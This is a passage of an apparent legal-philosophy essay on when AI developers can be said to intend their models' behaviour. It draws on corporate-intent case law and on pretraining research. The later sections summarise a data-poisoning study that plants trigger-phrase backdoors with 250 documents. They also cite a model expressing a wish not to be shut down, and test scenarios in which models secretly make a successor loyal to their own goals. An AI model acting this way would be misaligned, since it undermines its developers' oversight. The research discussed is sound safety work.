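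Courts in American securities cases often have to decide whether a company had "scienter", meaning that it knew a statement to investors was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. Judge Posner's opinion in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.* (2008) dealt with Tellabs, a maker of equipment for fibre-optic networks. Tellabs had told investors that its main product was "still going strong" and that the successor was "available now". According to the complaint, its largest customer had just halved its orders for the old product, and Tellabs shipped none of the successor product during the roughly six months at issue.

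Posner refused to establish a company's intent by simply adding together what different employees knew. If a clerk accidentally overstates the company's earnings and senior managers repeat the figure in good faith, the company has no intent to deceive, even if the managers were careless. Otherwise the law would give it a state of mind that none of its employees had. But he thought investors could sometimes prove corporate scienter without naming the guilty individuals. Suppose General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in 2006 when it had sold none. Officials who knew the company well enough to recognise the falsehood would have had to approve so dramatic an announcement.

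This hypothetical rests on an inference about individuals, although people sometimes cite it as support for aggregation. Somebody at General Motors must have known the whole truth, and the investors don't have to find out who. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that announces its assistant never flatters users when it flatters them in nearly every conversation. It would not apply to a subtle fault that appears only in long conversations on one topic, because everyone who approved the release could easily have missed it.

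### When a group's view differs from its members' views

Posner allowed that collective intent was possible, observing that a panel of judges can share a decision without agreeing on everything in the opinion. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit examine what can go wrong when a group tries to agree on both a decision and the reasons for it, a problem they call the discursive dilemma.

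Suppose three teams must judge whether a new release will harm users. They all accept that it will if and only if the training reward favours flattery and flattery harms users. Their answers are as follows.

| Team | Does the reward favour flattery? | Does flattery harm users? | Will this release harm users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Yes | No | No |
| Policy | No | Yes | No |
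| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views contradict each other even though each team's own answers are consistent. Most teams think the reward favours flattery, and most think flattery harms users, but most deny that the reward favours something that harms users.

A cleverer voting rule won't reliably solve this. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent group view if it meets three fairly modest conditions. The rule must work for any consistent set of individual opinions, give each member equal weight, and settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. The teams therefore have to give something up. If they vote on the two premises and accept whatever follows, the group holds that the release will harm users, although two of its three teams disagree. If they vote only on the conclusion, they approve the release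 without any agreed reason for thinking it safe.

So a group can hold a view that most of its members reject, and which view it holds depends on how it makes decisions. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right, and List has since drawn a parallel with AI systems. This reasoning is less useful to a court trying to show what a company knew. In the bank case, employees A, B and C each had part of the picture and would presumably have accepted the rest, but here the training team has considered the claim that flattery harms users and rejected it. Counting only the "yes" answers would treat that disagreement as knowledge, and a two-to-one vote is weak evidence of knowledge.

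The way the company reached its decision also affects the causal path. If a release committee voted on the conclusion alone, the belief that led to the release was that it would do no harm. An outsider could combine the two majorities into a belief in harm, but that belief played no part in what the company did. The position is different if the company's rules say that a release must stop whenever both premises get a majority, and a manager overrides them. The company had then reached the view that the release would harm users, by its own procedure, and went ahead anyway. (Combining raters' preferences in a reward model raises related problems, but the raters aren't trying to reach a joint judgment.)

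### Measuring what a company can find out

Elija Perrier, in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a different way of combining what a company's people and computers hold. He treats corporate knowledge as an ability. A company knows something to the extent that it can retrieve the relevant information quickly and check it reliably. In slightly simplified notation, the score is:

S(φ) = max over π of (1 − ε(π)) / (1 + T(π)/τ)

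Here φ is a claim, such as "the new reward makes the model flatter users", and S(φ) is the company's score for it, between 0 and 1. A procedure π is any way the company has of checking the claim, such as searching its test records and asking a researcher to confirm the result. T(π) is the time or other resources the procedure is expected to take, and ε(π) is its overall error rate. The reference time τ depends on the context, and taking exactly that long halves a procedure's score. "Max" means that the company gets the score of its best procedure. The company counts as knowing φ if S(φ) reaches a threshold θ, which depends on the stakes and the legal standard.

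The error rate has three parts:

ε(π) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − g)(1 − v)

Here r is the rate at which the search misses documents or finds the wrong ones, g is the rate at which an AI system misreports documents when it writes the answer, and v is the rate at which the final check fails. The formula assumes the three kinds of error are independent.

Suppose that for one developer τ is one hour, r and g are 5 per cent, and v is 2 per cent. If a search and check take 15 minutes, the score is about 0.71. If the same evidence lies in different teams' files and takes 80 hours to assemble, the score falls to about 0.01, even though the company's employees know the same things in both cases. Here the proposal differs from the *Bank of New England* instruction, which would add up the teams' knowledge however hard it was to bring together.

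A high score alone shows only constructive knowledge, a legal term meaning that the company could and should have known. Perrier says a company has actual knowledge only if it has carried out a reliable procedure. He counts it as wilful blindness if a company deliberately avoids an easy, reliable check or hides documents in a store that its company-wide search excludes. Without this rule, a company could escape responsibility by making its records hard to search. But applying the rule requires someone to show why the records are hard to search, and the formula can't do that.

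The numbers also look more objective than they are, because somebody must choose τ and θ. The only demonstration in the paper is a toy simulation with 62 invented documents. And the score measures how well a company can check a claim, not whether the claim is true. Perrier gives the example of a medical device whose monitoring system finds a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, above a safety limit of 0.05 per cent. He says the claim that the device is safe therefore gets a low score. But finding a high failure rate changes neither the cost of the check nor its error rate, so by the formula the score should stay the same.

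The formula does not measure purpose. Two developers with identical records and search tools would get the same score for the claim that their reward causes flattery, even if one chose the reward to produce flattery and the other was trying to eliminate it.

### Choosing to keep knowledge apart

The usual reply to Devlin is that companies can keep the fragments separate. Directors decide who reports to whom, and a rule that depends on finding one fully informed person gives them a reason to make sure there isn't one. The legal scholar Paul Davies, whom Justice Edelman quoted, sees aggregation as a way to press companies to pass information to the employees who need it.

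In *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow*, Robert Thomas argues more broadly against requiring one guilty employee. Good organisations combine many people's work into something none of them could have produced alone, so serious wrongs by organisations will often not be the work of any one person. He argues that people blame an organisation most readily in these cases, and that machine learning will make such cases more common. This is a strong argument for holding companies responsible, but a weaker one about what they intended, because people also blame companies for carelessness.

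Companies often keep knowledge separate for innocent reasons as well. A developer may hide its test questions from the people who train the model, so that nobody can train it to pass the tests. Privacy rules may prevent engineers from reading the conversations in which users complain. If a court ignored every such barrier, it would credit the company with knowledge that the company had good reasons, and sometimes a legal duty, to keep apart.

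In other cases, the teams know too little between them to predict the model's behaviour. The only warning OpenAI described from before it released its flattering update to GPT-4o was some testers' vague unease. Combined with what the training staff knew, that unease would have been a reason to investigate, but it would not have shown that the model would flatter the public.

Justice Edelman's judgment suggests a better way to deal with the deliberate separation of knowledge. He accepted that a company might act unconscionably, even if no individual did, when it adopts procedures intended to ensure that nobody has the relevant knowledge. The same might be true if the people who designed the procedures were reckless about serious consequences. On this approach, a court can blame the company for its procedures without adding together what different innocent individuals knew.

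But the arrangement shows an intention about knowledge, which may differ from an intention about the model. An executive might keep test results away from the release team so that its members can honestly say they knew of no problem. He intends them to be ignorant, and he probably suspects that the tests found something. The model's flattery of users does not express his intention unless he also wants it or is virtually certain that it will occur.

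## Organisational culture: reading intention from policies, systems and habits

In *Kojic*, Justice Edelman was willing to blame a company for adopting procedures intended to keep its staff ignorant. The organisational culture approach extends this reasoning to all of a company's policies, systems and habits. Under this approach, a court can use them to determine what the company intended or knew, even if nobody senior had the whole plan in mind, and does not have to add up what different employees knew.

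### Corporate culture in Australia's Criminal Code

Section 12.3 of the Criminal Code covers offences that require intention, knowledge or recklessness. A company has the required state of mind if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. Prosecutors can prove this in four ways, two of which resemble identification. One is to show that the board committed or authorised the offence. The other is to show that a "high managerial agent" did, meaning someone whose conduct may fairly be assumed to represent the company's policy. In that case, the company has a defence if it took proper care to prevent what happened.

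The other two ways require prosecutors to show either that the company's culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. Corporate culture means "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company generally or in the part where the activity took place. A court can consider whether the employee who broke the law had good reason to expect a senior manager's approval. A developer's written ban on training with private messages would therefore be a poor defence if its engineers reasonably believed that their director would approve such training.

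The legal scholar Eric Colvin argues that the culture provisions can create an intention that no employee had. *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, part of the Attorney-General's Department's guide for practitioners, rejects this reading. Its example is a building firm with a poor safety culture, whose crane driver breaches safety standards and kills a colleague. The firm could be guilty of manslaughter by negligence, but if its culture alone could supply an intention, nothing would distinguish manslaughter from murder. The guide concludes that some employee, however junior, must have had the state of mind that the offence requires. If this is right, section 12.3 cannot be used to attribute an intention to a company whose model flatters users when nobody there meant it to.

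Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions. According to an article in the magazine *04:05 Issue 7*, many federal criminal statutes exclude the Code's corporate provisions because they are so broad, and the Fair Work Act, which governs employment, excluded them until recently. Even where the provisions apply, proving a company's state of mind under the Code can be "extremely difficult", according to Mondaq's *Elements of a criminal offence*. Best Lawyers reports that in 2024 Parliament created a separate offence of failing to prevent the bribery of foreign officials because the earlier law had proved too hard to use.

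### From decision structures to systems

In *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), the philosopher Peter French gave an influential account of how a company could have intentions of its own. His account rests on the company's internal decision structure, which has two parts. One is its organisation chart, which sets out who reports to whom and who may decide what. The other is a set of rules, including procedures and basic policies, for recognising when a decision is the company's. Suppose three directors vote to buy a rival. One wants a bigger job, another owes the seller a favour, and the third wants the meeting to end. If they followed the company's procedure and the purchase fits its policy of expansion, then on French's account the company bought the rival in order to expand, although none of the directors voted for that reason.

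In *Rethinking Public Responsibility* (2024), Bant counts French among the main influences on Systems Intentionality, her theory that a company shows its state of mind through the systems of conduct it actually runs. She explains the theory with the example of a cook following a cake recipe, building on Diamantis's idea that people extend their minds with aids such as recipes and maps.

Anyone watching the cook can tell that she means to bake and that she is doing it to make a cake. They can also tell that she knows what flour is and how to beat eggs, because she couldn't follow the recipe otherwise. Her intentions are just as clear if she uses a food processor for one of the steps. Bant concludes that a company's intentions are also just as clear when it automates part of its work.

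What a recipe leaves out is as much a part of it as the ingredients. For example, the cook bakes the mixture and does not fry it. Bant therefore treats steps that a company omits or removes, such as a check on customers' circumstances, as part of the design of its system.

Now suppose the recipe is for a cake but the cook makes pancakes. The first time, she can plausibly say she made a mistake. If she keeps making pancakes and serving them to customers, Bant thinks we must conclude that she intends to make pancakes, regardless of the recipe. Likewise, a company's daily practice is stronger evidence of its intentions than its written policy, and how it responds once it knows the results is also evidence.

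Bant applies this to Australian financial firms whose automated systems kept charging customers for life insurance after they had died. Executives told a royal commission that the charges were accidental and blamed old computer systems. Bant replies that a firm selling life insurance knows its customers will die. These firms set up systems that would keep taking money until somebody intervened, had no working process for catching the deaths, and continued for long periods despite complaints. She accepts that real errors happen, for example when a programmer miscopies a rule into code, but thinks the company should have to prove them.

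Her argument is more persuasive about checks that a company removed than about checks it never had. Someone has to decide to remove a check, and usually has a reason. A check that never existed may be missing because nobody thought of it, and then its absence is evidence of carelessness at most. But if the company keeps getting complaints about the problem, it can no longer say that nobody thought of it.

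### The college that removed its safeguards

The most important test of Systems Intentionality was the High Court of Australia case *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which sold online diplomas costing up to $20,000. Under a federal loan scheme, the government paid the fees to the college, and each student owed the government that amount plus a 20 per cent loan fee. Students became liable for each unit of study if they were still enrolled two weeks into it.

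The college recruited students through sales agents, who earned commission when a recruit passed the first of these dates. This gave the agents a reason to sign up people who didn't understand the debt or couldn't do the course. The college knew about the problem and had two safeguards against it. Staff phoned applicants about 48 hours after they applied, when the agent would no longer be present, to check that they understood the commitment and were able to study. Staff also monitored new students' attendance online and, before the debt arose, withdrew anyone who was inactive and couldn't be reached.

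Enrolments fell from April 2015, and agents complained that the process was "convoluted and difficult". The college dropped both safeguards on 7 September. Agents could start the checking call themselves, during enrolment and with the applicant beside them, and the college no longer withdrew students it couldn't reach. Soon a few hundred people were joining every week, as many as the college had previously been teaching in total. Its revenue from the scheme in December was more than 50 times the average for July and August.

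| | About ten months before the change | About three months after it |
|---|---|---|
| Course enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that passed the first date | 61% | 82% |
| Of those, never logged in to the course | 28% | 87% |
| Of those, completed no unit of competency | 82% | 99% |
| Fees claimed and not refunded | $7.4 million | $54.2 million |

The college stopped enrolling students in December, after the government capped its loans, but kept claiming fees for existing students until September 2016. The consumer regulator sued under section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law, which prohibits unconscionable conduct in trade and can apply to a whole "system of conduct". The regulator won at trial and on appeal, and the High Court dismissed the college's final appeal in August 2024.

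The college argued that making misconduct harder to detect was not unconscionable unless it had intended the misconduct to happen. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot rejected this, holding that the statute allows a court to consider a foreseeable increase in risk without finding that intention. They also noted that misconduct by agents was already common, so the college was not merely risking it. But they accepted that intending agents to mislead people differed from intending to keep more people enrolled while knowing that agents misled them. The college had done the latter, and had taken advantage of the people affected.

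Justice Gordon and Justice Edelman went further. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Bant (2025) reports in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* that both judges used this reasoning to find that the college had knowingly and intentionally engaged in the unconscionable conduct. Justice Edelman called the approach "systems liability" and held that a court could establish a company's state of mind without evidence about the individuals responsible. According to Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, he recognised that a company's knowledge can be "implicit in a system". Cheong counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting Justice Gordon's reasoning. Bant (2025) is slightly more cautious and calls their endorsement "arguable".

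The case is an imperfect example of a company knowing something that none of its people knew, because the High Court held that Blake Wills, the parent company's chief operating officer, was knowingly involved from the day the safeguards ended. The court did not require him to have known that the conduct was unconscionable in law. Wills helped to oversee the changes and briefly ran the college. In December 2014 he had discussed an investigation of a separate online campus that did not withdraw inactive students, where about 85 per cent of students had passed the first date without ever logging in. In 2025 the Federal Court imposed substantial penalties on the college, its parent company and a senior executive, according to Sprintlaw's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Productivity Partners Pty Ltd*.

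### Beyond one Australian statute

Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* predicted that the decision would affect almost every kind of corporate wrongdoing, including through AI. The judgments give this some support, since neither Justice Gordon nor Justice Edelman confined the reasoning to unconscionable conduct, and Justice Edelman thought section 21 reflected a more general principle. But the court had to decide only whether this college had broken this law, so later courts could treat the broader statements as non-binding commentary. Bant describes the court's endorsement of her model as "necessarily partial and constrained".

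The judgments also leave a role for senior people. According to a passage quoted in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the actions of automated processes can count as a company's own if they arise out of a system built "with the authority of senior persons controlling the company". An AI model's replies could therefore count as the company's acts even though no employee writes them, as long as the company's leaders authorised the system that produces them. But this would not show that the company intended what the replies said.

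Cheong argues that English courts are already moving towards this kind of reasoning without saying so. He cites *Chandler*, *Vedanta* and *Okpabi*, in which people harmed by a subsidiary's operations sued its parent company. The courts considered how far the parent had involved itself in managing those operations, for example through group-wide safety policies. These cases show judges examining how an organisation works and not just what one director thought. But they concern negligence, which requires no intention, so they only weakly support reading intention from systems. When Parliament reformed the law on corporate crime, it chose the senior manager rule in section 250, although Bant reports that the Law Commission of England and Wales had thought her model worth trying in legislation.

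### Reading purpose from Robodebt

Bant's most detailed example is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that calculated debts automatically. Australians on welfare must report what they earn each fortnight, and their benefits depend on it. From 2016 the government took people's annual income, divided it by 26, and treated the result as what they had earned in every fortnight. If this was more than they had reported while on benefits, the government told them they owed money.

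Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was $26,000, so the system would count her as earning $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. It would then bill her for benefits she was entitled to. Many people are on welfare because their income is unstable, so the method was bound to produce false debts.

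Ministers later said that officials had not properly informed them, and senior officials said they had not understood the system. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement of a class action over the scheme, called it a "massive failure of public administration". He thought that proving ministers and officials should have known that averaging was unreliable would not be enough to prove they knew the scheme was unlawful.

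Under Bant's model, nobody has to prove what any of them knew. In her view, the government must have intended to run the scheme, because nobody can run a system successfully without meaning to. It must also have known the scheme's basic features, including that it averaged incomes that varied. These features inevitably produced false debts, so she concludes that the government knew the scheme would produce them.

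She looks for the scheme's purpose in the steps around the calculation. Officials had previously used averaging mostly as a first step in investigating a person's entitlement, but the new scheme made it the main basis for debts and removed most human checks. Recipients had to disprove their debts, often with wage records from years earlier that nobody had told them to keep. The government added penalties for people who did not respond, took money from tax refunds, and abolished a six-year limit on recovering debts. The government never appealed when recipients won at a tribunal, and only appeal decisions were published, so other recipients could not learn from these wins.

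Bant argues that the scheme's purpose was to raise new revenue, although ministers had said it was to protect the integrity of the welfare system. She argues that the scheme could raise much of this revenue only if many people were unable or unwilling to dispute false debts. She finds serious recklessness and, more tentatively, a predatory purpose.

The case for knowledge is strong, because anyone could have done the arithmetic before the scheme began. The case for a predatory purpose is weaker, because officials who believed that most of the debts were genuine, and wanted to collect them cheaply, might also have removed human checks and made recipients do the work. The tribunal cases help to separate the two explanations. A government that believed in its method would have had good reason to appeal when it lost, and one that had stopped believing in it should have ended the scheme. Instead,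 the government continued the scheme without appealing until shortly before a court case in November 2019, when it conceded that averaging was unlawful. This is good evidence of bad faith in the later years, but weaker evidence of what anybody wanted in 2016. The intention may have changed over time, because people can start a scheme for one reason and continue it for a worse one. Bant thinks it stayed the same throughout because the core of the scheme did.

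A developer that knows every step of its training process may still not know that the model will flatter users until it tests the model or hears from the public. Bant's presumption that an organisation knows what its system will do is therefore much less reliable for model training than for Robodebt's method of dividing annual income by 26.

### What weak safety testing shows

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook proposes applying Systems Intentionality to AI developers. He is concerned with crimes that AI agents commit without anyone at the developer intending or foreseeing them, perhaps because of poor data, missing safeguards or too little testing. He would attribute a reckless state of mind to a company that has a poor safety culture, no safety standards and no process for testing its products. He acknowledges that this would require changes to civil and criminal law.

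Krook is right to speak of recklessness, though even that will not always be justified. On Bant's definition, a company is reckless if it means to run a system, knows what harm the system is apt to cause, and unreasonably goes ahead. A developer that releases an untested model means to release it untested. If the danger is obvious, or earlier models have caused the same harm, its decision to go ahead is reckless. If the danger is new and nobody thought of it, the developer is at most negligent. Neither case shows that the developer wanted the harm or was virtually certain it would happen, so weak testing alone does not establish content match.

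Krook also suggests we can deduce from such a release that the company did not intend safety features to guard its agent. That may be true, but intending to leave out safeguards is different from intending the harm they might have prevented, just as a homeowner who chooses to leave the door unlocked does not intend a burglary.

Removing a test that works is stronger evidence of intention. Suppose a developer's reliable test for flattery blocks two releases in a row. Usage is falling, so managers drop the test and release the next model. The new model flatters users and people complain, but the company leaves it in place because usage has recovered. Before the release, the managers may only have been reckless. Once they have seen the results, they are virtually certain that the model will go on flattering people, but they keep it running. Under *Woollin*, a jury could find that they obliquely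 intended the flattery from then on.

Even this would go further than *Productivity Partners* requires. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* emphasises that the college lost even though there was no evidence that its decision makers wanted students to suffer. The decision shows that a company can do wrong by removing safeguards, but Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot did not find that the college intended its agents' misconduct.

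The best evidence of direct intention is that the company's plan depends on the behaviour. Bant sees a predatory purpose in a business model that makes money only if there are vulnerable customers to exploit. About 85 per cent of the fees the college kept after the change came from people who had never logged in, so it had at least come to rely heavily on them. For a developer, the evidence might be a forecast that assumes flattered users will renew their subscriptions, followed by an instruction to strengthen the reward for flattery when it fades. The instruction matters because people who adjust a system to keep a behaviour going are aiming at that behaviour.

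OpenAI's flattering update of 2025 looks quite different, because the company had no test for flattery to remove and began to withdraw the update within days. Bant would give OpenAI's written rule against flattery little weight if the company's practice contradicted it, but the quick withdrawal was also part of that practice, and it was consistent with the rule.

### Vagueness, hindsight and mixed cultures

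Justice Edelman himself acknowledged in *Productivity Partners* that the values behind "unconscionable" are very general. In a passage reproduced in *Birds and unconscionability* (2024), he repeated a comparison of the concept to the category "small brown bird", which is of little use to an ornithologist. This criticism mainly concerns the standard for condemning conduct, and a court could infer a company's purpose from its systems without calling anything unconscionable. But Systems Intentionality is also vague. Bant says that a system should be viewed at "a certain level of generality", and the intention a court finds can depend on the level it chooses. For example, "training assistants that people enjoy" and "rewarding agreement whether or not it is correct" might describe the same process, but only the second sounds like an intention to flatter.

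The college's system was easy to describe because the college changed it on a known date for known reasons. If a developer keeps good records, an investigator may likewise be able to describe its system in the terms staff used when they decided to change it, and ask which alternatives they turned down. Where a process has grown up over years without such decisions, different observers could reasonably read different purposes into it.

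In hindsight, almost any harmful system can look designed for harm. Section 21 guards against this by forbidding courts to consider circumstances that were not reasonably foreseeable at the time. The findings against the college also relied on what it and Wills knew before September 2015. Systems Intentionality has no such built-in rule, and requiring companies to prove their mistakes, as it does, makes the danger worse. Developers would be especially exposed because a model can behave in ways that surprise everyone. The fairest remedy is to date the evidence. A fault that first appears a month after release can show what the company was willing to tolerate from then on, but not what it intended when it trained the model.

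Large companies also have several cultures. Section 12.3 allows for this by including the culture of the part of the company where the activity took place. Bant does not find this odd, since a person can be a loyal friend and diligent scholar and still cheat on his taxes. The college had one enrolment system, so it was clear which practice mattered. An AI developer's policy team, however, might write training examples that discourage flattery while its training team rewards the same model based on ratings that encourage it. Bant's preference for actual practice over written policy does not help to choose between them, because both are actual practices.

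An experiment might show that the ratings cause the flattery, because it disappears when the developer removes them. But the training team may have wanted only satisfied users, in which case the company has two conflicting systems, neither designed to produce flattery. The company's response to that conflict would reveal more about its intentions. If managers learn that the ratings are overwhelming the policy team's examples and keep the ratings at full strength because usage is rising, they have decided which aim comes first, knowing what the model will do.

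## Pretraining: behaviour learned from text that many strangers wrote

Two groups of people shape a model during pretraining. The authors wrote the text, mostly for other people to read and often before language models existed. The developer's staff chose which text to use, filtered some of it out, and showed the model some sources more often than others.

### Authors who never thought of a model

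In *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), Anthropic searched for the training text that influenced an answer in which a model expressed a desire not to be shut down. For the largest model it studied, the most influential passages had themes such as survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs.

Suppose one of those passages came from a novel about a robot that begs for its life. The novelist wanted to move her readers and did not intend any chatbot to plead with its users, so there is no content match. There is also no causal path from her intention to the model's behaviour, because the developer's software collected her novel along with billions of other pages and would have done so whatever she meant by it.

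Some writers may want something close to the behaviour a model learns from their text. A man who posts abuse online, for example, may want abuse to spread, and a model trained on his posts may turn out abusive. But even if he idly hoped for this, the model would probably behave the same way without his posts. Anthropic found that a small fraction of the training data had most of the influence on a given output, but that the influence of any single passage was still slight.

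The writers also had no shared intention. Thousands of novelists have written about rebellious robots, but they never agreed on a plan, and many of them meant their stories as warnings.

### Text planted on purpose

An outsider can also plant text to change a model's behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text this takes. They pretrained models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and gave the larger models proportionally more ordinary text. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They trained 72 models in all, three for each configuration.

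They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger phrase meant that the output had visibly broken down. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models saw over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack.

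The person who plants such text satisfies both conditions. He intends a model to behave this way, and it does so because of what he wrote. His plan works only if the developer's staff collect text from the open web, but he expects them to. He gets no feedback during training and may not know which company will use his text, so he has less control over the result than a developer would. Still, if a model breaks down after one particular phrase and otherwise works normally, that is very unlikely to be an accident.

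When someone outside the company plants text in the training data, the behaviour it produces expresses that person's intention and not that of anyone on the staff. The staff might be negligent if they never screened for planted text, but it is unclear how great the danger is. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive realistic fine-tuning. In a related experiment, a trigger phrase made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

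An outsider can also influence a model by removing text. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that anyone who filters or manipulates public data can influence models that other developers train on it, without those developers knowing. If the curator of a popular dataset quietly deleted every account of a massacre so that models would not mention it, the models' omission would express the curator's intention, even if the curator had never dealt with the companies that trained them.

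### What the developer's staff can change

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents, which depicted AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. Existing AI models wrote the extra documents. (Models can also pick up traits from a teacher model in less obvious ways.)

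The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning.

| Training text | Scenarios that the extra documents covered | Scenarios that they did not cover |
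|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, and a large part of the difference remained. With instructions in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action in 9 per cent of the covered scenarios, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

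The good behaviour of the 9 per cent model expresses the researchers' intention about as clearly as a pretrained model's behaviour can. They added the text to see whether it would improve conduct, and comparison with an otherwise similar model shows that it did. They also found that adding such text only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. This helps with attribution because a late addition is a separate decision with its own date and approver. A developer can also test its effect without repeating all of pretraining, which took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip for each full run in this study.

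Bad behaviour is harder to attribute. After fine-tuning, the model given extra text about badly behaved AI did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. A malicious manager who added this text throughout pretraining to produce a worse assistant would have produced a slightly better one. Adding it only late in pretraining did cause lasting harm. Because the results depend so much on timing, and fine-tuning can also have unexpected effects, staff will seldom be virtually certain what a choice of pretraining data will do. So a developer that trains on ordinary web text, including gloomy science fiction, does not obliquely intend the resulting misconduct.

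These numbers come from small models, one training run for each mixture, and questions with only two answer options. The fine-tuning was also simpler than a leading developer's, and its safety examples covered toxic content and misuse, not the scenarios in the test. More thorough fine-tuning might have closed more of the gap.

Filtering seems to have more lasting effects on what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to train a model that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They listed technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In the final stage of training, a milder version passed flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which cleared roughly half of them.

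The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed topics, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps mostly failed to restore the knowledge. The safeguards developers usually add after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

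O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a few documents, and less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. The results from Tice and colleagues fit this fairly well, since removing text about AI improved the model's conduct, but adding good examples improved it much more.

The strong filter also shows the difference between direct and oblique intention. The researchers directly intended the model to be ignorant of dangerous biology, because they wanted that result. They obliquely intended the loss of some harmless biology papers, which they did not want but knew would follow from their choice to filter too much rather than too little. It doesn't follow that they intended the model to be worse at ordinary biology, because a model can still learn a subject when some papers on it are removed.

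### Tracing behaviour back to text

Most developers won't train a second model to find out where a behaviour came from. A cheaper method is the influence function, a statistical technique for estimating how an output would change if the developer removed one training document and trained the model again. In the notation of Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the influence of a document z on an output z′ is:

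I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. When the gradients for z and z′ point in similar directions, learning to predict the document also makes the output more likely, so the score is high. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, emphasises weight changes that do little damage to the model's other predictions. Calculating H exactly is impossible for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

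Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether these approximations find the right text. They removed all the training sentences they could find with a certain feature, such as a grammatical pattern or both names in a fact, and trained a second model without them. When only the original model had learned the pattern or fact, they examined the ten sentences with the highest influence scores. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 per cent of these sentences had the feature, but for facts at most 35 per cent did. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top sentences for facts like "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names. Such a sentence may well have helped the model learn the fact, but it is poor evidence against whoever wrote or selected it. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores could lead to "unwarranted blame".

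*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the paper behind Anthropic's shutdown example, analysed only pretrained models. It cautions that its results concern which text made the model able to give a response before fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant gave that response instead of another.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach and searches for exact matches. It covers all the training data of OLMo, a family of fully open models. For the largest of these, that is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The system sorts every position in this text alphabetically by the words that follow it, which lets it find the longest passages that a response shares with the training data. It then keeps the rarer passages and displays the documents that contain them. The whole process takes about four and a half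 seconds.

As Liu and colleagues point out, a match doesn't prove that the document caused the response. Many documents may contain the same phrase, and the model could have produced it without having seen any of them. The method also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that it performed poorly on longer code once someone renamed the variables. Newer techniques such as *Concept Influence* look for the data behind a general behaviour rather than an exact string of words.

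Even a perfect trace would show only where a behaviour came from, not why the text was in the training data. Suppose a trace connects a model's insults to an archive of forum posts. A manager may have included the archive because she wanted a ruder assistant or one that understood slang, or she may not have known it was there. The trace would be the same in all three cases. But an investigator could use it to identify which decision to examine, and the emails and test results from that decision might show what the manager wanted.

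### Memorised lyrics in Munich

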